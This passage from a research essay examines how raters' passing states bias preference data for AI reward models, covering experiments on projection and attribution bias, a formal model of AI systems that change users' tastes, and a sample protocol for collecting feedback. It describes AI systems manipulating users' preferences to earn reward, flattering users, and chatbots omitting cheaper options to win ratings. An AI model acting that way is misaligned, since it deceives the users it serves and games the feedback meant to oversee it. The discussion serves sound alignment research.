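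The study's most persuasive result comes from 223 people who guessed twice about fresh workers, who had done only 5 rounds. Their first guesses, made when they were fresh themselves, were about right. After another 15 rounds, they lowered their guesses by about 19%, and the number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by about a quarter. They had learned nothing in between that should have changed their view of fresh workers.

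One group's results fit less well. These predictors had first guessed about tired workers while fresh. When they later guessed about fresh workers while tired, their average guess was 11.2, slightly above the truth. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that the high first guesses pulled up the later ones, a possibility that had led them to include a group with no earlier guess. Their explanation is plausible, but the clearest evidence of underestimation then depends on which guesses one counts.

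A rival explanation is information projection, in which people assume that others know what they know. Tired predictors might have learned that the task was worse than it looked and assumed that fresh workers knew this too. This may account for part of the tired predictors' error, but it can't easily explain the errors of fresh predictors, who had no such knowledge to project.

Another 298 workers predicted their own willingness. While fresh, they expected that after 20 rounds they would do about 22 more for $3, but once they had finished the 20, they were willing to do only 17. They overestimated by about 30%, while fresh predictors overestimated other people's willingness by about 50%. People may therefore project more onto others than onto their future selves, but the comparison holds only if they were about equally uncertain in both cases.

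Research on projection onto others has had mixed results. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch describe an experiment in which people who had just exercised were more likely to think thirst would bother lost hikers more than hunger would. They also cite a 2000 study by Engelmann and Strobel, in which people stopped overestimating how similar others were to them once they saw what others had chosen. Engelmann and Strobel later argued that their experiment had made this information unrealistically easy to get. In 2021, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels found that people choosing for others still projected after learning about those others' preferences.

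A study can also fail at an earlier stage, if the state it relies on doesn't change tastes. In a 2019 comment on a well-known gym study, März found that the effect on attendance, which the evidence for projection bias depended on, disappeared under a more appropriate method of estimation. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch expected predictors who took longer over the task to be more tired and so to project more, but found no relationship between time taken and projection.

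### Blaming the product for the mood

People may also credit a product with enjoyment that came from the state they were in when they tried it. In *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*, Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019) call this attribution bias. Someone who first tries a restaurant while very hungry may later remember the food as excellent, although much of their enjoyment came from hunger. Unlike projection bias, this error comes from the person's state during an earlier experience, so it can persist after they are fed and rested.

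To test this, Haggag and colleagues randomly varied how thirsty people were before they tried a new drink. They also studied whether good weather on their last trip made amusement park visitors more likely to return. They reported attribution bias in both studies. However, the publications index of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics lists their article as retracted, without giving a reason. The article also appears in a library catalogue under a second identifier, so the retraction flag may concern a duplicate record and not the findings. Until the journal's own notice settles this, the results shouldn't carry much weight.

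Other evidence for the idea comes from the US Military Academy, which assigns students to class times more or less at random. In *Attribution Bias in Major Decisions*, Haggag, Patterson and colleagues (2021) found that students whose introductory class in a subject met at 7:30 a.m. were about 10% less likely to major in that subject. They found a similar effect when students came to the class straight from other classes. The students seem to have blamed the subject for their tiredness. Teaching or learning might also be worse at that hour, but Haggag and colleagues argue that such explanations fit the full pattern of results less well.

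If raters do the same, waiting until they are rested to ask about an AI system would not fully solve the problem. Someone who first used a chatbot at the end of a long shift might continue to think of it as tedious. However, no one in these studies rated a chatbot, and a daily user has many more chances to correct a bad first impression than a student in an introductory course.

### What carries over to people judging AI output

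The tiredness experiment is the closest match to paid annotation. Online workers did a repetitive task for small sums, and those making predictions had to judge what other people would want. If a company asks annotators which answer a typical user would prefer, it is reasonable to expect tired annotators to imagine users too much like themselves. They might, for instance, underestimate users' patience for a long answer.

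None of these experiments tested whether a rater's state changes the relative appeal of two answers, which must happen for the bias to affect a pairwise label. Tiredness clearly affects whether people want to do more tedious work, but it may hardly affect whether they prefer one explanation of a tax form to another. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch themselves suggest that projection may be weaker where preferences depend on feelings that are less physical than tiredness. A preference for a formal tone probably depends less on physical feelings than a preference for brevity does.

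The direction of the error is more likely to carry over to preference data than its size. A 2.7% rise in convertible sales or a 4.7% rise in solar installations reflects how many customers changed their decision in a particular market. The number of labels that would flip in a preference dataset depends instead on how close each pair of answers is and how much tastes differ between states, so using either percentage as α in the formula would be a mistake.

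People seem to show projection bias even when the stakes are high or they have long experience. The solar panels cost about as much as a car, and the snack experiment concerned ordinary hunger. So there is little reason to think that annotators would avoid the bias just by being careful or experienced. Predictors in the tiredness experiment had a small financial incentive to be accurate, and those who said they were extremely confident about at least one guess changed their guesses by an average of 27% when they became tired, compared with 15% for the rest. A rater's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether their prediction has this bias.

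A developer can test whether labels depend on the rater's state without knowing whether projection or salience causes the dependence, but the cause matters for correcting the labels. The projection formula implies an error proportional to the difference between the two states, so a developer could estimate α from ordinary days and apply it to unusual ones. If the cause is salience, the error may grow faster than that as states become more unusual, and the correction would then be too small for the most distorted labels.

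Most of this evidence doesn't apply to comparisons people make on the spot, because the car, solar, insurance and mug studies all concern choices or predictions about the future. Attribution bias could still affect these comparisons if the rater draws on earlier experience with the system, but there is less evidence for that.

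## Deciding which tastes the reward should serve

Calling a prediction of taste biased assumes that the taste at the time of use is the right standard. The projection-bias formula splits a reported preference into a use-state part and an elicitation-state part, but the algebra doesn't establish that the second part is the error. Someone who trusted a user's calm choices in the settings more than the same user's reactions when reading a reply in a rush could keep the second part and discard the first. A developer therefore has to decide which taste counts before correcting anything, and for some kinds of change in taste there is no agreed answer.

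### For and against the taste at the time of use

The simplest argument for later taste is that the person who uses a reply has to live with it. A second argument is that the usual alternative, taking people's choices at face value, is weak. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) point out in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* that economists who equate welfare with choice can never find that someone chose badly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed judging choices by how people feel as they live through the results, which makes mistakes visible and gives a common measure when tastes change. For instance, an addict and a non-addict may each get what they want, and the addict can still be worse off.

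Loewenstein and Ubel share Kahneman's doubts about choice but don't think feelings should replace it. They asked patients with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen for waste, to imagine having 120 months to live and to say how many they would give up for normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, although the patients' moods were close to those of healthy people. A policy that counted only mood would treat a rise in paraplegia as almost harmless. People also care about things that barely affect their mood, such as meaning and capabilities they may never use. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that no single criterion works in every context.

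The patients may have overestimated how much better life without a colostomy would be, as the people awaiting kidney transplants did. But they knew from experience what living with one was like, so their answers can't be dismissed as a healthy person's misprediction. "Taste at the time of use" can therefore mean either how pleased someone is or what they would choose at that moment. A user can enjoy a flattering review of their essay and still, while reading it, wish for an honest one.

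*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

A developer who always sided with later taste would have the assistant place the order. Alice's first request need not contain any mistake, though. She presumably asked for the rule because she expected to want fast food later. Someone with strong projection bias who felt no craving at the time would have seen less need for it. Her instruction limits how the assistant may act on her later tastes, so "correcting" it as a bad forecast would misread it.

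*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing AI systems, compares such rules to Odysseus having himself bound before he heard the Sirens. Refusing a person's later request can protect their agency if their surroundings have predictably captured them. But it is hard to tell when that has happened, because Alice may be giving in to a craving or may have reconsidered how she wants to live.

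Offering people a choice of settings might help a developer decide which tastes the reward should serve. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) says that people who know they will face temptation value ways to bind themselves, while people who are merely unsure about the future prefer to keep their options open. People who don't recognize their problem value neither. This last group probably includes many people with strong projection bias, so the test would be least informative about the main group a developer wants to identify.

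In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejects the idea that either self's values alone should settle a choice. He argues that when deciding whether to adopt a child, he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. Carroll and colleagues describe his proposal as a weighted average of those selves' utilities. This complicates correcting projection bias, because a biased prediction is also a weighted average of present and later taste. A person who means to predict their later taste, but has an α of 0.4, gives the same label as a person who foresees it perfectly and deliberately gives their present taste 40% of the weight. Only the first person has made an error, and we can't tell from the label alone which person gave it.

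### When the system can change the person

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to make these disagreements precise. The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has states of the world, actions the system can take, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Their *dynamic reward* version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. It consists of

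- a set of world states s, a set of cognitive states θ and a set of actions a;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), under which an action can change the person as well as the world;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ.

The same event can now have several scores, one for each cognitive state. A person can also have views about how the system should treat them after they change. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it maximizes the expected total of R_θ over the whole period. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

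In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown them at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. No policy satisfies both versions of Bob, because the original wants the system never to show him such material, even if he becomes a believer, while the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show it.

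Suppose the system maximizes *real-time reward*, which scores each step by Bob's taste at that step. Over three steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, more than leaving him alone would earn. Over ten steps it earns 800. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible tastes and can switch from the first to the second but not back. If the switch makes a higher long-run average reward possible, a system maximizing real-time reward over a long enough period has an incentive to cause it, whatever the person thought of the change beforehand. They regard recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time as close to this case.

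Scoring everything by Bob's *initial* taste is safer if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward, the best policy under that reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later recovered, the system would try to draw him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the reward model later may not help, because a person kept in one state will keep asking for what that state makes them want.

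Serving a person's initial taste doesn't even reliably prevent the system from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system serving his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although each step would be worth −10 to him by his new taste.

Carroll and colleagues don't model projection bias, but their two objectives correspond roughly to using feedback with and without a correction for it. A developer who collects tastes once and applies them to every later occasion is close to using initial reward. Correcting the labels towards the taste at the time of use moves the target closer to real-time reward. The correction may then reduce the risk of lock-in but create a new incentive to change people, if the system can change them and the training horizon is long enough for doing so to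 increase reward.

### Why none of the eight objectives settles it

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. For each one, the table lists the taste used to judge the system's actions and the main weakness they found.

| Objective | Taste that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The taste at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
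| Initial reward | The taste at the start | Can lock that taste in |
| Natural shifts | The tastes the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those tastes, and can still favor influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The taste at each step, with any influence on tastes forbidden | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The taste at each step, ignoring later steps | Makes the system less capable, and clickbait still pays |
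| Privileged reward | One taste that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every taste the person could reach | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

They propose ParetoUD, which allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every reachable taste. Among those, it selects one that can't be improved by one taste without becoming worse by another. For Bob, only inaction qualifies. Overall, they find that every objective either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

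The tiny, hand-built examples prove that each objective can fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail in a real product. More data wouldn't prevent these failures, since they occur even when the designer knows all the tastes the person could have and how each action would change them.

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result and say that Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that adding up his scores assumes the two Bobs use comparable scales. Natural Bob might wish to lower his −100 enough to outweigh all the later gains, but the conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own score, and the two could continue this indefinitely.

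Carroll and colleagues' most troubling example for a developer who wants a general formula is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once energized, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so an objective that uses only the rewards and transitions has to treat the two alike. Yet many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of the trainer. The model arguably leaves out whatever separates encouragement from manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could reliably capture it in people's reported rewards.

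Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want developers to govern how an AI system changes people, instead of looking for the right moment at which to measure their tastes. The changes should be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They point out that schools and treatments for addiction shape preferences on purpose, so a ban on all influence would rule out some influence that people value. This aim is more attractive than inaction, but a converted Bob might endorse his new views on reflection, and someone would still have to decide whether his reflection counts. As of August 2026, the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) still counts change over time among the field's main challenges. One approach it covers measures how satisfied people are with a whole course of events, rather than with single outputs.

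### Hurry, habit and influence

Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that changes in values can be brief or lasting, and can come from within a person or from outside. These differences matter more to a developer than finding a single objective, because the case for correcting feedback is much stronger for some changes than for others.

Correction is least contested for temporary states such as hurry. The user in the earlier example predicts at leisure that detailed replies will be worth +0.2 to them in a rush, but the true value is −1. They were trying to predict what would suit their rushed self, not to impose detail on it, and would presumably accept −1 if somebody pointed out the error. Unlike the two Bobs, the leisured and rushed selves agree about what should happen on each kind of occasion. One reward function can therefore cover both, with hurry treated as part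 of the situation, like the prompt. Carroll and colleagues similarly doubt that a person's reward has changed when they have just eaten breakfast and don't want another.

There are practical reasons too. People are rushed only some of the time, so a developer can compare a person's prediction with what they later say when rushed, and an assistant has little influence over how busy its user is. But people may want protection even from a brief state, as with Alice's craving and perhaps Diana's tiredness. A user might ask in advance for detailed replies when rushed because that is when they make careless mistakes. Before correcting such an instruction, a developer needs to know whether the user was predicting what they would want or setting a rule.

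People disagree more about which taste the reward should serve when the change in taste is lasting. Someone learning to program may want every step explained now and underestimate how soon they will find that tedious. They would probably want the assistant's answers next year to follow their later, better-informed taste, but not its answers today.

Habits are less benign. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, people who form habits and have projection bias consume too much early in life and then save less than they planned. Similarly, a user who lets an assistant write all their emails may not foresee how reluctant they will become to write their own. Once the habit has formed, they will prefer the assistant's drafts by a wider margin, so correcting their early labels towards that later taste would increase the reward for feeding the habit. Pairwise data would show the wider margin but not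 whether the user had become less content with both options.

Developers who can see that answers have changed may still not know what kind of change it was. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in every session. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time on average, with more changes on harder pairs. Some gradually relied on fewer facts about the patients. That could be fatigue, which a developer would want to ignore, or people working out what they really think, which a developer would want to follow. The choices alone couldn't show which it was. These were immediate moral judgments by laypeople over at most two weeks, so they are evidence of unstable answers, not of projection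 bias.

Correction is most contested when the system changes the user's tastes. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if people's preferences depend on how a system operates, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them. The user's later tastes are then no longer an independent standard for judging the system. For example, months of flattery might teach a user to dislike criticism. If a developer then corrects the user's earlier request for frank feedback to match the new taste, the developer rewards the system for having changed it.

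Some users object to such influence in principle. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a survey of preferences about AI, 18% of respondents opposed systems that push a position and try to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Still, an outside cause doesn't make a change illegitimate. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is raining, perceives that it is, and changes their view without any loss of autonomy. Similarly, a good AI tutor changes what students want to read, but it would get no credit for this if the developer based the reward only on the tastes students would have had without it.

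Carroll and colleagues discuss two philosophical attempts to separate good influence from bad. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected that successful manipulation would pass this test, and proposed that the person should approve both before and after. Bob's conversion passes the first test but fails the second. The stricter test would also rule out the trainer's nudging Diana if her objection when tired is her considered view, so it shares some of ParetoUD's caution. Without a better test, a developer can still correct forecasts about hurry and other states that the system didn't cause, and keep following the user's earlier request where the system may have changed the user's taste.

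## Collecting feedback that needs less correction

Under the projection formula, the error in a forecast is α times the gap between a person's present and later tastes. A developer who wants to serve people's tastes at the time of use can therefore reduce the error without knowing α by asking them when they are in the relevant state or after they have been in it. Most of the methods below do one of these, and a few try to improve the forecast itself. The evidence comes largely from patients and shoppers, and nobody seems to have tested any of these methods against projection bias in feedback for AI.

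### Recording the state and the time

An analyst can match a label to the rater's state only if that state was recorded. Timestamps take almost no effort to collect, and a rater can report being tired or in a hurry with one tap. The record should also include the occasion the answer is for, so that an analyst can tell forecasts from immediate judgments.

Time of day is a decent proxy for some states, such as hunger in the snack experiment. Tiredness may be harder to infer, since how long Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's participants spent on the task didn't predict how much they projected. Paid annotators who are asked directly have a reason to hide tiredness if they think admitting it will lose them work, so their answers shouldn't affect their pay.

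Recording the state doesn't improve a single label. It only makes the later steps possible.

### Crossing elicitation states with use states

In the snack experiment, both hungry and sated people answered questions about times when they would be hungry and times when they would be sated. A developer can use the same design with calm and hurried users. For the earlier hypothetical user with an α of 0.4, being calm or hurried when asked changes the answer by 1.2, whether the question is about a calm occasion or a hurried one.

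A developer who only needs training labels could collect just the matched combinations, in which calm raters judge what is preferred in a calm state and rushed raters judge what is preferred in a rushed one. The mismatched combinations are worth paying for if the developer also wants to measure the bias.

Varying only when people are asked is cheaper but less informative. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which heroin addicts chose between extra cash and an extra dose of a maintenance drug, both to be received five days later. Those who chose just before that day's dose valued the extra dose almost twice as highly as those who chose just after it. Present craving clearly affected their choices, but we can't tell from the comparison which group was closer to what it would want in five days.

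When a use state is rare or hard to reach, a developer can ask other people who are in that state now. Their answers can differ greatly from those of people who only imagine it. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, 10% of healthy people said they would accept grueling chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42% of people who had cancer. However, the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, users who are usually in a hurry may prefer short replies even when they have time. Putting annotators under a countdown avoids this problem, but it may not feel much like being late for a meeting.

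### Prompting at random moments

If a developer waits for users to volunteer feedback, the timing depends on their moods. Prompting users at random moments prevents this. Psychologists use the same method, called ecological momentary assessment, to ask people about their feelings during ordinary life. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) used it to study why healthy people underestimate the well-being of people who are seriously ill.

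If the questions are about future occasions, random timing recovers only a person's average taste, because projection still shrinks the difference between states. Random timing also fails if people ignore prompts selectively. Suppose the invented user is rushed half the time, and answers 80% of prompts when unhurried but only 20% when rushed. Four fifths of the answers then come from unhurried moments. Forecasts spread evenly over both kinds of occasion will average 0.86 in favor of detail, when the true average is 0.5.

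The developer could weight each answer by one divided by the response rate in its state, which is 1.25 for the leisured answers and 5 for the rushed ones. This would restore the 0.5, but only if the developer knows which unanswered prompts arrived during a rush. The developer might be able to learn that from people's calendars, but this would reduce their privacy. The weighting also works only if the rushed moments when people answer are like the ones when they don't. That seems doubtful, because people are most likely to ignore a prompt when they are busiest.

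### Asking again after a delay

Asking the person again helps if their state has changed since the first answer. If the invented user forecasts a rushed occasion once at leisure (+0.2) and once in a rush (−1), the average is −0.4, which at least has the right sign. If both requests come on quiet Sundays, the user answers +0.2 both times, and the answers are consistent but wrong.

The delay therefore has to suit the state, since hurry can pass in an hour, while a habit may take months to form. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care. The patients' will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, fluctuated by an average of 30% over 12 hours and by more than 60% over 30 days. A second interview half a day later would have missed much of this change.

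People also change their answers for no obvious reason, as many did when Keswani and colleagues repeated questions about kidney patients. To allow for that, a developer can repeat some questions when people are in the same state as when they first answered, and see how often their answers still change. Asking at the moment of use is not always best, because the answer can reflect temptation as well as taste, as the second round of the snack experiment suggested.

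Cooling-off laws apply the same idea to shopping by letting consumers cancel certain purchases within a few days. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that these laws could reduce the harm from projection bias in two ways. Buyers get time to reflect, and sellers have less reason to excite buyers who can later return the goods. This is a theoretical argument that they don't test. The Chinese insurance buyers cancelled more often when the air cleared, which shows that people use such a period, but also that their second decision depends on conditions at the time. A short cooling-off period may therefore just replace the influence of one passing state with that of another.

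For an AI assistant, a cooling-off rule could mean that a new setting becomes permanent only after the user confirms it in a different state. Suppose the invented user is deciding whether to have detailed replies on rushed occasions, and makes the two choices independently. They would approve the setting 55% of the time when asked at leisure and 27% when asked in a rush, so they would approve it both times only 15% of the time. The rule blocks most of the mistakes, but it also blocks good choices. The user does prefer detailed replies on leisured occasions, yet they would approve that setting both times only 61% of the time, compared with 88% if the developer asked once at leisure. Requiring confirmation favors whatever the default is, so it makes most sense for settings that are hard to undo.

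### Asking after use

People who give feedback after using something don't have to predict how they will feel about it. But collecting feedback this way is slower, and many users will never report back. A user who received a brief reply also can't say from experience whether a detailed one would have been better. Randomly giving users brief or detailed replies on similar occasions would let them try both, though they would sometimes get the worse one. Firms do something similar with free trials, which Loewenstein and colleagues suggest can overcome projection bias for goods that people grow to like.

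People's reports of their own experience contain errors too. *Misimagining the unimaginable* (2005), a review of research on chronic illness and disability, concludes that patients misreport their well-being, although healthy people also mispredict it. Shifting rating scales may again be part of the cause. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* compares two ways of questioning people in rehabilitation after a spinal cord injury. They seemed to anticipate their adaptation accurately when they said how much time they would trade for better health, but a change in how they read the rating scale seemed to distort their ratings. The results are preliminary, but they favor asking "which would have suited you better?" over asking for a score out of five.

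A rating given right after reading may still come too early. The best-known example is the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI linked to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A user who reads that their business plan is brilliant can press thumbs-up and discover months later that it wasn't. This failure is related to projection bias because the feedback comes before the consequences, but the user has misjudged the plan rather than their own tastes.

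### Simulating hindsight

Waiting for real consequences takes time, and someone has to suffer the consequences of the bad advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating them instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, rests on a distinction between two estimates of how well a conversation with an AI will turn out for the user:

- *foresight value* is the user's expected utility, given what the person judging the conversation believes about the world after it;
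- *hindsight value* is the user's expected utility, given what a separate world model (here, a language model that predicts outcomes) expects.

An AI system can raise foresight value by making people too optimistic, but this can't raise hindsight value as long as the world model doesn't receive the system's reply. In training, a user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and the world model simulates the outcome before an evaluator gives any feedback.

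Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each setting the user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose one of three options or none. Each option had a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all the details, while the user had to ask for them.

The chatbots were small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The larger Llama 3.1 70B played the user, the evaluator and the world model, and produced 11,000 comparisons of two chatbots' service for each setting. Some chatbots learned from feedback given right after the conversation, and others from feedback given after "partial hindsight", in which the user found out whether their choice met the requirement, or "oracle hindsight", which revealed everything. As a check on the simulated evaluator, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios,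 and the majority agreed with its preference in all ten.

In the shopping setting, true utility was −1 if the user bought something that failed the requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Immediate feedback raised Llama 2's average satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71, which is worse than buying nothing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model served as the world model, so the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to help. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, where hindsight improved utility.

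Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama 3. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
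| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on immediate ratings, because those ratings barely distinguish the two chatbots.

Partial hindsight can still reward a chatbot for leaving out information. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot mentioned only a $950 model and omitted a suitable one at $770. The customer bought the $950 model, and the simulated outcome did not reveal the cheaper one.

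Hindsight simulation corrects mistaken beliefs about outcomes, which are a different problem from projection bias. Liang and colleagues prove that showing more of the future brings an evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who sees all of it. If the evaluator sees N further steps, the error in the difference between two options' rewards is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

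where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed. Their model has room for the person's mood, as something that can affect beliefs and actions, but mood doesn't change how much an outcome is worth.

A simulation could accurately show the invented user that they will have one minute to read Monday's summary. They would still report +0.2 for the detailed version, because the projection formula already assumes they know they will be rushed, and seeing the outcome doesn't put them in that state. The effect of simulation on projection bias is untested, since the experimenters in the human study assigned the requirements, and a participant's need for 8K resolution didn't depend on their mood. A vivid enough simulation might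 bring people's answers closer to the ones they give in a real rush, and this would be fairly easy to check.

### Asking people to think about how they will adapt

Forecasts might also improve if people thought more broadly when making them. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe studies in which football fans who first thought about what else would occupy them made less extreme predictions about how a win or loss would affect their happiness. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that in a 2003 working paper by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, a wide range of such exercises backfired, making healthy people's estimates of patients' quality of life even lower.

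Asking about adaptation worked better. In the same research, published as *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel et al., 2005), people recalled an upsetting event and considered how their feelings about it had changed. They then rated life with paraplegia more highly, closer to what patients report.

Later results are mixed. In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) asked 359 people to weigh programs that would save people with paraplegia against programs that would save healthy people. Those who first did an adaptation exercise placed more value on the lives of people with paraplegia, although the evidence was modest (p-values of 0.03 and 0.05). In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008), the same researchers tested the exercise with 1,117 people and four chronic conditions and found no effect on the value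 people gave to life with each condition. They speculate that the exercise changes how people expect an illness to feel but not how much they would give up to avoid it.

If they're right, this is discouraging for preference data, because a pairwise label is a choice, not a prediction of feeling. But the 2005 study also used trade-offs, so the type of question can't be the whole explanation.

An adaptation prompt suits lasting changes better than passing ones. A new programmer could recall how quickly they tired of step-by-step help with the last tool they learned, but people don't adapt to Monday's rush in the same way. The prompt may also work partly by suggestion, since its wording suggests which way people should adjust their answers. A developer would need to compare prompted forecasts with what the same people say later, and drop the prompt if it shifts the forecasts too far.

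### Training raters and rewording the question

Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the preference model used to interpret them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), tested this with a driving game on a grid. Participants learned the scoring rules and then compared short stretches of driving. Under the *partial return* model, people prefer the stretch that earns more points, while under the *regret* model, they prefer the one that departs less from the best possible play. The models can predict different choices because a driver can earn few points in a stretch while heading sensibly for a large prize.

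Training worked for both models when people stayed in the same game, with ten people in each group. It improved the reward learned under the regret model but not under partial return. When people moved to a new game, the partial-return training still shifted their answers and the regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game wore people out. (Tired raters are an awkward side effect for anyone trying to keep passing states out of the data.)

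Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people in each group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had written it to encourage a third model.

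The wording of the question therefore matters, and its effects are hard to predict without a pilot. Neither these models nor the training dealt with states that change people's tastes. For forecasts, the obvious wording change is to name the occasion, because some annotators who read "which is better?" will think about now and others about later. But an annotator can understand that the question is about Monday and still project Sunday's mood onto it.

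Practice may not fix this problem. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people bid for objects on behalf of buyers and learned after each of five rounds whether they had offered too much or too little. They bid too low at first, because they underestimated how attached the owners were to the objects, and gradually reached the most profitable level. When the experimenters replaced the object with another of similar value, the bids started too low again. Raters who learn to predict which summaries they will like might likewise have to learn this again for travel plans.

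### A sample protocol for a personal assistant

The schedule below is for an assistant that has to decide how long to make its replies and summaries, where the main state affecting people's preferences is hurry. It follows from the evidence above, but nobody has tested it, and the frequencies are guesses that a pilot should adjust. Each question comes with a one-tap check of whether the person is in a hurry.

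| Question | When | Who | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which of these two replies do you want now?" | At random moments while they are using the assistant | Every user who agrees to take part | Twice a week |
| "Which would you want for this occasion next week?" | At least a day ahead, in a calm or a hurried moment | A paid panel of users | Once a week |
| "Which would have suited you better?" | Later on the day of that occasion | The same panel | Once a week |
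| "Is this a guess at what you'll want, or a rule to keep even if you later ask for something else?" | When they save a standing preference | Everyone who saves one | Once per setting |
| "Do you want to keep this setting?" | After at least a week, once when calm and once when hurried | Everyone who called it a guess | Twice, then every three months |

Most of the training data should come from the first question, and the reward model should take how hurried the person is as an input. The question requires little forecasting, and because the prompts appear during real use, people answer in the states in which they use the assistant. The developer should log unanswered prompts. It should also repeat about one comparison in ten, with the person in the same state as before, to measure how much answers vary when the state hasn't changed.

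The panel's forecasts should stay out of the training data because they are meant to measure the bias. Over four weeks, each member makes forecasts both while calm and while hurried, about both calm and hurried occasions, in random order. On each occasion, the assistant delivers the brief or the detailed version at random, regardless of the forecast, and shows the other version when it asks the follow-up question. The panel size needed depends on how strongly hurry shifts members' choices.

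The developer shouldn't correct a setting that the user calls a rule, because it isn't a forecast. The three-monthly check is meant to catch slower changes, such as a beginner becoming an expert. By then the assistant may have shaped what the user wants, so the developer should keep the original answer alongside the new one.

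## Checking a preference dataset for the bias

A developer can check an existing preference dataset for projection bias only if some of its labels are choices for a later occasion, so the first step is to read the exact question that raters answered.

PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models, fails this check because its instructions don't specify an occasion. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), raters were instructed to use their "subjective judgement".

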